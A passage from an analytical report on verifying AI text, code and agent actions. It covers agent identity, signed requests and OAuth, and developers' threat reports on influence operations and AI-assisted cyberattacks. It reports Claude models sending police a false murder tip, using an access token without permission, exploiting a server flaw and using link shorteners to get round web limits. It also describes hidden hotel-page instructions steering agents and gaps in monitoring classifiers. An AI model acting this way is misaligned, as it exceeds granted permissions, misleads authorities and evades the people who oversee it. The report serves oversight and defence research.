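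Finally, reviewers have more to check than they can handle. Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible vulnerabilities that it rated as serious. By the time of the company's first update, people had assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6% of those. The volunteers and small teams who maintain such projects have become a major bottleneck, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities of all severities to 680 projects and knew of patches for only 629. Knowing which of the other 4,458 were in AI-written code would not get them fixed sooner.

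## Actions taken by AI agents

A reviewer can read a program before anyone runs it, but an agent's action leaves behind only its effect, such as a booked room or a deleted folder, and whatever records the computers involved have kept. Overseeing actions therefore depends heavily on who keeps those records and whether anyone reads them.

### Why an action has no content to mark

When someone books a hotel room online, the browser sends the hotel's server a web request containing the address of the page, the details from the form and some headers, which are lines of technical information such as the browser's name. For a double room for two nights, the form details may be just "double" and "2". An agent booking the same room has to send the same details.

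A watermark needs some choice of wording, and an agent's request to book two nights leaves none. If the agent sent "3" instead of "2" to embed a signal, it would book an extra night. Metadata is little better, because the sender writes the headers. An agent that works in an ordinary browser on its user's own computer may send exactly what the user would have sent.

A site can still look for signs of automation, such as clicks that come too fast. Like detecting AI-written text, this is guesswork, and it becomes less reliable as agents use websites more like people do.

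The web's designers did not plan for AI agents. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, require visitors to show human abilities before they can enter. The only formal way to tell software which pages it may visit is robots.txt, a 1994 file format meant for search engines, and compliance with it is voluntary.

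Anyone who wants to know whether an agent acted, and for whom, therefore needs evidence from outside the form's contents, such as the sender's identity, the permission for the request or records made at the time.

### Identifiers and signed requests

The usefulness of an agent's identifier depends on what exactly it names. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the model, the agent configured from it, the copy running on a particular computer, and the permission granted by a person or organisation. "Claude Haiku 4.5" names a model, so every customer's copy shares that name. Two firms can give the model different instructions and tools, so a hotel that learns only the model's name knows little about what the agent is there to do.

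Bandara and colleagues propose that agents put their identity, the person they represent and their purpose in the request's headers. This would take little effort and would help with agents that identify themselves truthfully, but any sender can put false information in these headers. Sites may also block agents that identify themselves. Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of internet traffic, began in July 2025 to block AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages in bulk) unless they have explicit permission. If sites treat agents the same way, operators will have an incentive to hide that their requests come from agents. Bandara and colleagues propose that sites limit the number of requests instead, which would remove some of that incentive.

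A signature makes an identifier hard to fake. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, are developing a signature method called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator holds a private key and publishes the matching public key. The operator's software signs parts of each request, such as the site's address and the signature's expiry time, and the site checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the private key and that nobody has altered the signed parts.

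The signature identifies the agent's operator, which may be a company with millions of users, but not which user the agent is acting for. It doesn't have to cover the form's contents, and if it doesn't, it isn't evidence of what the agent typed. A missing signature isn't evidence that a visitor is human, because people's browsers don't normally sign requests this way and neither do agents whose operators want to stay unnoticed.

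### Delegated permission

An agent needs permission to act in someone's account. The usual system for granting it is OAuth, which lets a person connect, for example, a calendar to a travel app without sharing a password. The person logs in to the calendar service and approves limited access. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the app or agent sends with each request. The service can check that the token is genuine, is still valid and allows the action.

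A service can't verify from an ordinary access token whether its holder is the one a person approved. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard while working on a researcher's statistics project. Claude used the token to query the agency's database without paying the fee. The server accepted the token, but nobody had given Claude permission to use it that way.

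Permission is also harder to trace when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose a booking agent hands the payment to a second agent, which asks a third to convert the currency. Each should have narrower permission than the one before, so that the currency agent can't book flights. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that no standard in use lets a hotel check the whole chain of permissions back to the traveller.

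### Receipts and logs

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) combines permission checks, receipts and a log in one design. It places a gateway, a separate program that the agent can't modify, between the agent and its tools. Each user message carries a code computed with that user's secret key, which the gateway uses to identify whose authority the agent is acting on. Before a tool runs, the gateway checks the requested action against that user's rules, such as which web addresses the agent may contact, and logs its decision.

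Kodathala tested 15 models against eight kinds of attack. On their own, the fully evaluated models refused 38% to 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive one refused only half. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded. In simulated banking tasks, the gateway stopped all seven actions that attackers had prompted, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The identity check seems to matter a good deal, since rules without it blocked four of nine documented incidents, while the full design blocked all nine.

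The gateway also issues a QR code as a receipt for each message it accepts, and the code usually still works in a screenshot. The receipt proves that the gateway accepted an instruction, but it doesn't prove that a hotel received a booking. As with most text watermarks, anyone who can check a receipt could also make one, so a hotel would have to ask the gateway's operator whether a receipt was real.

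Each entry in the log contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Someone with full control of the database could hide the change by recomputing all the later fingerprints, unless an outsider holds a copy of the latest one. The log covers only actions that pass through the gateway, and the fingerprints can't show that an entry was accurate when it was written.

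Even a complete list of an agent's actions can fail to show why the agent took one of them. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk limit the company had replaced a year earlier. Six months later an auditor questions the approval, and no record shows which version of the policy the agent read.

Repeating an agent's search may not show what the agent originally found. Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 queries several times each through a common kind of search that matches documents by meaning, and the results varied between runs for 80% of the queries. Their own system records the exact version of every document an agent reads.

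### One booking from instruction to effect

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room in Lyon for two nights, at no more than €150 a night. Several checks are possible during this task, and different people can see the results.

| Step | Possible check | Who can see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller gives the instruction | Login or signed message | The traveller and the agent's provider |
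| The agent compares hotels | Log of the pages it read | The provider, and sometimes the traveller |
| The agent prepares to book | Spending rules, or the traveller's approval | The traveller and whoever runs the agent |
| The request reaches the booking site | Signed request and account token | The booking site and the agent's operator |
| The site charges the card | Card limits and fraud checks | The bank, the payment company and the site |
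| The hotel reserves the room | Booking record and confirmation | The hotel, the site and the traveller |

Suppose the agent books a non-refundable room at €140. The booking passes every automatic check because the login was genuine, the signature was valid, the token allowed bookings, and the price was under the limit. But it is the wrong room, and someone has to compare the instruction with the confirmation to notice. The hotel and the bank can't do this because they never saw the instruction. The traveller can, but may not look closely until the trip is cancelled.

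A valid identity shows who sent the request, but it can't show whether the booking was right, because that depends on what the traveller wanted. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential can establish what an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do, partly because the same model can respond differently to the same input. They list checking an agent's intent among five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes.

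The traveller can turn some wishes into rules, such as a price limit or a ban on non-refundable rooms. This works only for wishes the traveller thinks of in advance and software can test, and "somewhere quiet" is hard to test. Kodathala acknowledges that a series of permitted steps can also add up to an unwanted result. If a confirmation is slow, the agent might book a second room on another site, and each booking would be within the price limit.

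Other people can also influence the agent. A hotel's web page might contain hidden instructions for visiting agents to choose that hotel. The request would still come from the right agent with the traveller's permission. Kodathala's gateway doesn't check for such instructions, but it limits the damage to what the traveller's rules allow.

It is unclear who should pay when an AI agent makes a mistake, such as booking the wrong room. Otsuka and colleagues find that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent goes beyond its instructions.

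### How much is in place

Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations give their agents separate identities. Another 45.6% run agents on shared keys, and the rest let them use credentials meant for people. If three agents share a key and one of them deletes a customer's folder, the log may show the key and the time but not which agent did it.

Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, drafts, regulations and guidelines in April 2026 and judged only one ready for use. That one, WIMSE/SPIFFE, gives running programs short-lived credentials that identify them, but it doesn't cover what they may do. Five others were rated partial solutions, including OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, which is widely used to connect models to tools and omits identity by design.

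One of the five is AIMS, a draft submitted to the IETF that combines existing standards into a scheme for agent identity. Its security sections were still unwritten. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper that named five focus areas but didn't explain how to implement them. A separate US initiative on agent standards began in February 2026.

Developers have not filled the gap themselves. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most don't identify themselves as AI by default to the people and websites they deal with. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent goes further than most by signing its web requests. The EU's requirement that agents identify themselves wouldn't cover a request to a booking site's server.

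Traffic figures give little idea of how much agents do online, because they tend to miss the actions that are hardest to identify. Bandara and colleagues cite Cloudflare's finding that in mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back to a website, but that was a crawler Cloudflare could recognise. An agent that books a hotel in its user's browser may look like a human visitor.

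### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms.

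The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the website contained no description of a perpetrator. Bot Mutiny reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

The tip went to spam, for reasons the police haven't explained, and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to the police, or 8 October, according to a note in Anthropic's report. The police called the delay unacceptable.

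Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and other actions that Claude models took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web access. Anthropic judges that the real-world impact was minimal.

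That judgement is hard to check. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report is Anthropic's account of its own products. The report doesn't give the number of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how often Claude does such things.

Most of the cases emerged from a review of transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a run. The review began in July, but Anthropic looked first for incidents as serious as the break-ins it had already disclosed, and only later for milder ones. The evidence of the false tip was probably there from the first night, but no one looked for it for ten weeks.

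A text watermark wouldn't have helped, because the tip was only about 30 words long. Delegated permission wouldn't have helped either, since the form accepted tips without a name. A receipt would have gone unread, like the other records.

If the police website checked signatures, a signed request could have shown the police that same night that Anthropic's software had sent the tip, and they could have asked the company about it the next day. The signature would not have shown that the tip was false. A real witness might ask an agent to fill in the form, so a police force that discarded every tip from an agent could lose genuine evidence.

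A check before the agent submitted the form would have come earliest. Banning the agent from submitting forms on outside websites would have prevented the tip, but it would also have made the test less realistic, because many ordinary web tasks end with a form. Anthropic could instead have required a person's approval or used copies of real sites.

Anthropic already uses checks of this general kind. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It might well have let the tip through, because visiting websites was part of the task.

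According to Bot Mutiny, newer tools blocked every case in the October report when Anthropic tried them. This was an easy test, since the company already knew what to look for. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour reliably.

### Whether actions are easier to oversee than text

The Philadelphia case also supports an objection to the argument's second premise, that agent actions are among the hardest outputs to verify. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that after Anthropic contacted the police, they found the submission in the website's tip records. Someone who receives an anonymous essay has no comparable records to check.

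Many important actions pass through an account, a payment system or a server, and the organisations that run these keep records for billing, security and fraud prevention. Unlike watermarks, these records don't depend on the AI developer's cooperation. They can also provide more useful information. A bank investigating a disputed hotel payment needs to know whose card was used and who authorised the payment, but may not care whether a person or an agent made it. If the payment was wrong, the bank can often reverse it.

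Outsiders sometimes notice an agent's actions too. Rijo reports that the operator of a link-shortening service Claude had used contacted Anthropic, presumably after seeing unusual activity.

The objection is convincing for purchases and most actions inside accounts, but much weaker for anonymous forms. The police had a short message and a time, while a hotel would have had a card number and a name. Records also may not show that an AI was involved, because an agent using a person's account appears in the log under that person's name. If the aim is to find out who was responsible, the second premise is therefore about right for an anonymous form and probably wrong for a hotel booking.

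Records also help little until someone searches them, and there can be far too many to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude gained access to real systems during security tests. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found that set only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

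Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Reading them at a minute each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. However, outside tests have found gaps in developers' internal monitoring of their agents, so how reassuring this result is depends on the quality of the monitoring behind it.

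## What developers' reports of misuse show

AI developers can search their users' conversations for deliberate misuse as well as for a model's mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish some of what they find in threat reports. These reports are the main public evidence for the third premise, that people do serious harm with text, code and agents as well as with fake pictures and voices.

The threat reports support that premise. Influence operations, which are coordinated, deceptive campaigns to sway public opinion, use AI mainly for text. Spies and criminals use it to write code and act on other people's computers. But the reports can't show which modality does the most harm overall, because each company sees only its own users and chooses which cases to publish.

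### How far an operation spreads

In May 2024 OpenAI described five influence operations that had used its models. Two came from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, and they mainly generated text such as posts and comments, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads. Ben Nimmo, who later joined OpenAI as an investigator, devised the scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020. Its six categories are roughly:

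1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms but doesn't reach real communities there.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence.

An operation can spread very little and still be dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The network had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. It also built profiles of people inside Iran, sorted by details such as city, political alignment and arrest history. Anthropic gave the operation a low rating for spread, Category Two, but anyone profiled could be in serious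 trouble if the Iranian authorities obtained the files.

Companies also apply the scale differently. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that carried them. The operation would be in Category Two under the definition OpenAI used in 2024.

### Text in influence operations and scams

Anthropic's first published influence case, from early 2025, involved a service for hire. Claude wrote content and made tactical decisions for more than 100 bot accounts, according to AI News' *Anthropic Details Misuse of Claude AI in Influence and Fraud Campaigns*. Candid.Technology reports that the accounts had instructions to respond with humour or sarcasm if someone accused them of being bots. A one-line joke is far too short to hold a watermark, so the accuser couldn't have used a watermark to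 settle whether the account was a bot.

Later operations produced much more text, often without attracting readers. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. In Kenya, one person ordered political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and asked Claude to make them look spontaneous. Anthropic found no sign that the tweets reached real people.

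A text's reach seems to depend more on the account that posts it than on whether AI wrote it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One posted by an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while another posted by an account with 827 followers got 57. Nimmo said in 2024 that AI helps with volume and translation but doesn't solve the problem of distribution, KQED reported.

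Video has the same problem. OpenAI (2025) found that a YouTube channel with an AI newsreader had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. OpenAI saw no evidence that other people had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

Some operators reach readers by placing articles in news outlets that already have an audience. In a case OpenAI calls "No Bell", a ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia wrote articles about African politics. Many appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The operation's Facebook pages had few followers, but the planted articles put it at the low end of Category 4. A campaign called "Trolling Stone", which defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, also reached that level.

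In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two larger cases. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", used at least seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI put it in Category 4, although many of the articles drew few comments or reactions.

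The Russian case, "Dark Clark", was the first that OpenAI rated Category 5. It complicates the argument because the operation didn't rely on text alone. The operators ran a front research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they also used it for fake leaked documents. Much of the centre's research came from local staff who apparently didn't know they worked for Russians.

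Part of the effect of OpenAI's highest-rated case came from audio, which the marking rules cover well. In one fake clip, a water company employee claimed that the state was about to cut off the supply to La Paz, which prompted the Bolivian government to issue a denial. Another fake clip had Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians.

AI played a smaller part in another Russian front, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that ChatGPT wrote promotional posts and comments and designed logos for Telegram channels. But 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website were copies of other people's work, some credited to the wrong author. The site credited an article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. Even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged a copied academic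 article that a person wrote.

Operators who use AI images often combine them with text. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that generated comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The operators also asked for code to automate their social media logins. OpenAI rated the activity Category One.

Criminals also use AI-generated text to take money directly. A scam network, very likely in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. ChatGPT wrote its advertisements, a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and staff used ChatGPT to translate and write messages that pressed victims to pay for "missions". OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, though this estimate rests largely on the scammers' own records.

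### Code and actions in cyberattacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign linked to China that used Claude to automate large parts of its hacking. According to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025), the attackers targeted government agencies, technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers and breached a small number of them. By September 2026, Anthropic was seeing criminals and political activists work the same way.

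One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If the products did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

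Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. The software company couldn't have identified a request as criminal just by knowing that an agent had sent it.

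Information about a request's origin can even point to the wrong person. Several attackers stole API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use an AI model, and used them to run attacks, so the activity appeared under the names of the keys' owners. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys.

Writing code is the most common use of AI among the attackers that Anthropic has banned. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them, or 67.3%, used AI to write malware or other offensive tools.

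Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware already in use that relies on AI to change its behaviour while it runs. In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time seen an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) Google thinks its discovery may have prevented a planned mass attack.

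AI has changed the speed and cost of these attacks more than their methods. Anthropic's cases involve stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, which defenders know well. People still chose the targets, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step. An operation that runs by itself can hit more victims, but it doesn't necessarily do more harm to each of them.

### Fifteen cases compared

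The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether a mark would have helped someone outside the AI company notice or stop each operation. These judgements are deliberately generous. They assume that every AI tool marked whatever it could and that nobody removed the marks. They also assume that text needs about 200 tokens to hold a mark.

| Case | What AI produced | Who found it | Reach or effect | Would a mark have helped? |
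|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence for hire, 2025 | Posts, replies and decisions for bot accounts | Anthropic | At least four campaigns | Hardly; posts too short |
| Espionage linked to China, 2025 | Actions | Anthropic | A small number of breaches | No |
| Trolling Stone | Articles and comments | OpenAI | Low Category 4 | Perhaps, for editors |
| No Bell | Articles and posts | OpenAI, after a lead from Meta | Low Category 4 | Perhaps, for editors |
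| Rybar content farm | Posts, comments and some videos | OpenAI | High Category 3 | Hardly; posts too short |
| Data centre campaign | Comments, images and code | OpenAI | Category 1 | Hardly; AI cartoons are common |
| Burke Institute | Posts, comments and logos | OpenAI, starting from AI-written posts | Low Category 3 | Hardly; articles were copied |
| Dark Clark | Internal reports and fake leaked documents | OpenAI | Category 5 | Perhaps, for forgeries |
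| Bogus Bylines | Articles and comments | OpenAI | Category 4 | Perhaps, for editors |
| Central African radio station | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | Anthropic, after an outside tip | Category 4 | Hardly; audience listened on air |
| Network of 70 news sites | Articles | Anthropic | Category 2 | Hardly; no link to the operator |
| Kenyan tweets | Tweets in batches of 50 | Anthropic, after a tip from OpenAI | Category 1 | Hardly; posts too short |
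| Bangladeshi fake news | Headlines, stories and image prompts | Anthropic | Category 3 | Perhaps, through video labels |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Code and actions | Anthropic | More than 20 organisations targeted | No |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Code and actions | Anthropic | Data from about 200 organisations in one breach | No |

A mark might have helped in only five of the fifteen cases, but those five include four of the five operations that reached Category 4 or above. To spread that far, the operators mostly needed to get past an editor or convince the public that a document was real, and an editor or fact-checker could have tested for a mark.

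Even then, the test might not have added much. A watermark in one of Godsin's articles would have given an editor a reason to ask who he was, but a real academic might also use ChatGPT to translate an article, so the editor would still have had to check the author. The editor could have done that without a watermark by searching Norway's national research database, where OpenAI found no trace of him.

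Actual watermarks would also have done worse than the table assumes. The operators of both No Bell and Trolling Stone sometimes removed em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI, and doing so garbled one article. Deleting a few dashes would barely weaken a watermark, but people who go to that trouble would probably paraphrase the text if they knew it was watermarked. Operators in Russia already reach ChatGPT through VPNs, which make them appear to be in another country, and they could avoid OpenAI's EU-only text watermark by choosing a country outside the EU.

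### How investigators found the operations

Anthropic found most of the nine influence operations in its September report through its own detection systems and investigations. Two began with outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, alerted the company to the Russian behind the content of a radio station in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI shared the lead on the Kenya operation.

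Developers have an advantage over everyone else because they can read the prompts. The operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Iranian propagandists named their institutions in conversation. The Bangladeshi operator's program was called "fake_news_3.py". Unlike a watermark in the finished text, such details show who was behind the content and whether they meant to deceive.

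Investigators also look at how accounts and websites behave. The 70 news sites looked independent, but on 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The operator had registered all the domains within ten weeks and hosted them together. Those facts linked the sites to one account.

To trace how their models' text was used, developers compare it with what appears online, a form of provider logging. OpenAI found exact matches for many of the Rybar user's comments on X and Telegram, and Anthropic matched a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, word for word. This origin check works on a single tweet, but only the company with the records can run it, and a little rewriting makes a match harder to find.

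### Whether AI-written propaganda persuades people

AI-written propaganda can be persuasive even when few people see it. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024), Goldstein and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write articles making the same claims as articles from real covert propaganda campaigns. They surveyed 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4% agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

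In *Generative propaganda*, published in the same journal in 2025, Wack and colleagues studied a real website's switch to AI. The site, DCWeekly, has ties to Russia and began using an OpenAI model in September 2023 to rewrite other outlets' articles. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found articles from after the switch about as persuasive as earlier ones.

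The two studies suggest that AI lets propagandists produce more propaganda without making it less persuasive. They don't show that the propaganda changes elections or lasting opinions, because the researchers surveyed people just after giving them an article to read. Real propagandists have to find readers first, and most of the operations in the threat reports didn't find many. The before-and-after comparison of DCWeekly also can't rule out that the site grew partly for other reasons, such as more money or staff.

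### What the reports leave out

Counting published cases doesn't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It had chosen its early 2025 cases to illustrate emerging trends, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

The products a company sells also affect what misuse it sees. Claude doesn't generate images, so Anthropic's reports would contain mostly text, code and agent actions even if criminals preferred images. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts, probably for use in another company's model. OpenAI's reports are better evidence for the third premise because OpenAI also offers image and video generation, and its influence cases still consist mostly of text.

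Developers can see little of how people use models that run on their own computers. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned about this activity only because the user also asked ChatGPT for help with planning and reports.

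That campaign seems to have achieved little on the public internet, where the posts OpenAI found had few or no views. But an operator who used open-weight models for everything, including the paperwork, wouldn't appear in OpenAI's reports, so the published cases may over-represent careless operators.

Many of the figures also come from the operators. Dark Clark's staff reported their successes to a superior and had an obvious reason to exaggerate, though the Bolivian government's denial is independent evidence of one effect. A Turkish firm that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had a dashboard showing millions of views for one official's account, but Anthropic couldn't verify that figure.

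Developers also have their own interests. OpenAI devoted a whole report to the data centre campaign and a related one, although it rated them Category One. The operators were attacking data centres, which OpenAI depends on, and a connected network was spreading false claims about ChatGPT's security. The campaigns may well have been real, but the attention OpenAI gave them is poor evidence of how much they mattered.

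Evidence from victims helps correct for some of this. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, Google's security firm, at organisations that have been attacked. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account, Microsoft described the Russian spies' attack through hotel Wi-Fi. Outsiders can therefore confirm much of what the AI companies report about cyberattacks.

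### Harm done with pictures and voices

Some of the worst harm from generative AI involves pictures, video and voices, but this harm makes up little of these threat reports. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Many other people, most of them women and girls, have had their faces put into sexual images without their consent.

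Fake voices and faces are also effective in fraud because people trust someone who looks or sounds like a person they know. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and all the other colleagues were deepfakes. Scammers can also use a cloned voice to defraud a family by pretending to be a relative in trouble.

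Regulators therefore had good reason to pay attention to pictures and voices, regardless of what they could verify. Even there, marking AI output only partly limits the harm. The person in a sexual deepfake suffers whether or not viewers know it is fake, and an employee on a fraudulent video call would need a warning before making the payment. Many people who make such material also use tools that don't mark their output.

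None of this contradicts the third premise, which requires only that serious misuse extend beyond pictures and voices. The stolen identity records and the fake dating agency show that it does. No comparable evidence supports the stronger claim that text, code and agents now do more harm than deepfakes. Nobody has a common measure of harm for an abused child, a defrauded company and a planted article, and the threat reports weren't designed to provide one.

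## Whether difficulty of verification explains the gap

Deepfakes gave lawmakers a reason to start with pictures and voices, but not to leave out text, code and agent actions. According to the fourth premise, lawmakers left these out because they are hard to check. Economists have described how difficulty of checking can lead to neglect, and California's legislature gave a written reason when it dropped text from a bill in 2024.

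### Rewarding only what can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the mechanism in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, the worker spends less time on the other.

Suppose a platform employs a reviewer to check pictures and text for AI fakes. An hour on pictures is worth €40 to the platform and an hour on text €60, but only the picture work can be measured. On a flat wage, the reviewer splits a 40-hour week evenly and does work worth €2,000. If the platform pays more by adding a bonus for picture work, the reviewer works 45 hours but spends 40 of them on pictures and only 5 on text, and the work is worth €1,900.

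In the simplest version of the model, the employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all. The best bonus for an hour on the first task is then:

bonus = v₁ − s × v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values of an hour on each task, and s is the time the second task loses for each extra hour on the first. In the example, pictures gain 20 hours and text loses 15, so s is 0.75. The formula gives 40 − 45 = −€5, so the platform shouldn't pay a bonus. If an extra hour on pictures took only a quarter of an hour from text, the best bonus would be €25. Holmström and Milgrom also show that it can help to split the job between one person who does the measurable work for a bonus and another who does the rest for a flat wage.

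The model fits AI companies better than it fits lawmakers. A legislature that fines companies for unmarked pictures but not for unmarked text is like the employer who pays the bonus, so companies would probably assign their engineers to pictures. That result follows from the gap in the law but doesn't explain why the gap exists. The employer in the model knows that the second task matters and allows for it.

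Holmström and Milgrom's model can explain the gap itself only if we treat lawmakers as the workers and assume that voters reward them for results that are easy to see. That assumption may well be true, but the model doesn't show it.

### The test ban of 1963

In arms control, difficulty of verification did help decide what one rule covered. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted up to seven inspections a year at suspicious sites, but the Soviets suspected that inspectors would spy and offered no more than three.

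In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as the fallout stayed within the testing country's borders, and the two superpowers later carried out hundreds of them.

Even this case has a competing explanation. The public was afraid of fallout, and underground tests released much less of it, so the treaty dealt with the most visible harm first, much as deepfake laws do. But the governments had tried for years to ban both kinds of test and had argued about inspections throughout, so verification very likely mattered too.

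The comparison with AI law is limited because the risks differ. A country that kept to a treaty nobody could check might fall behind a rival that cheated, while a legislature that requires marks nobody can check mainly risks passing an ineffective law. Still, the precedent suggests looking for evidence that lawmakers tried to cover text or code and then gave up because they couldn't check it.

### How text dropped out of California's bill

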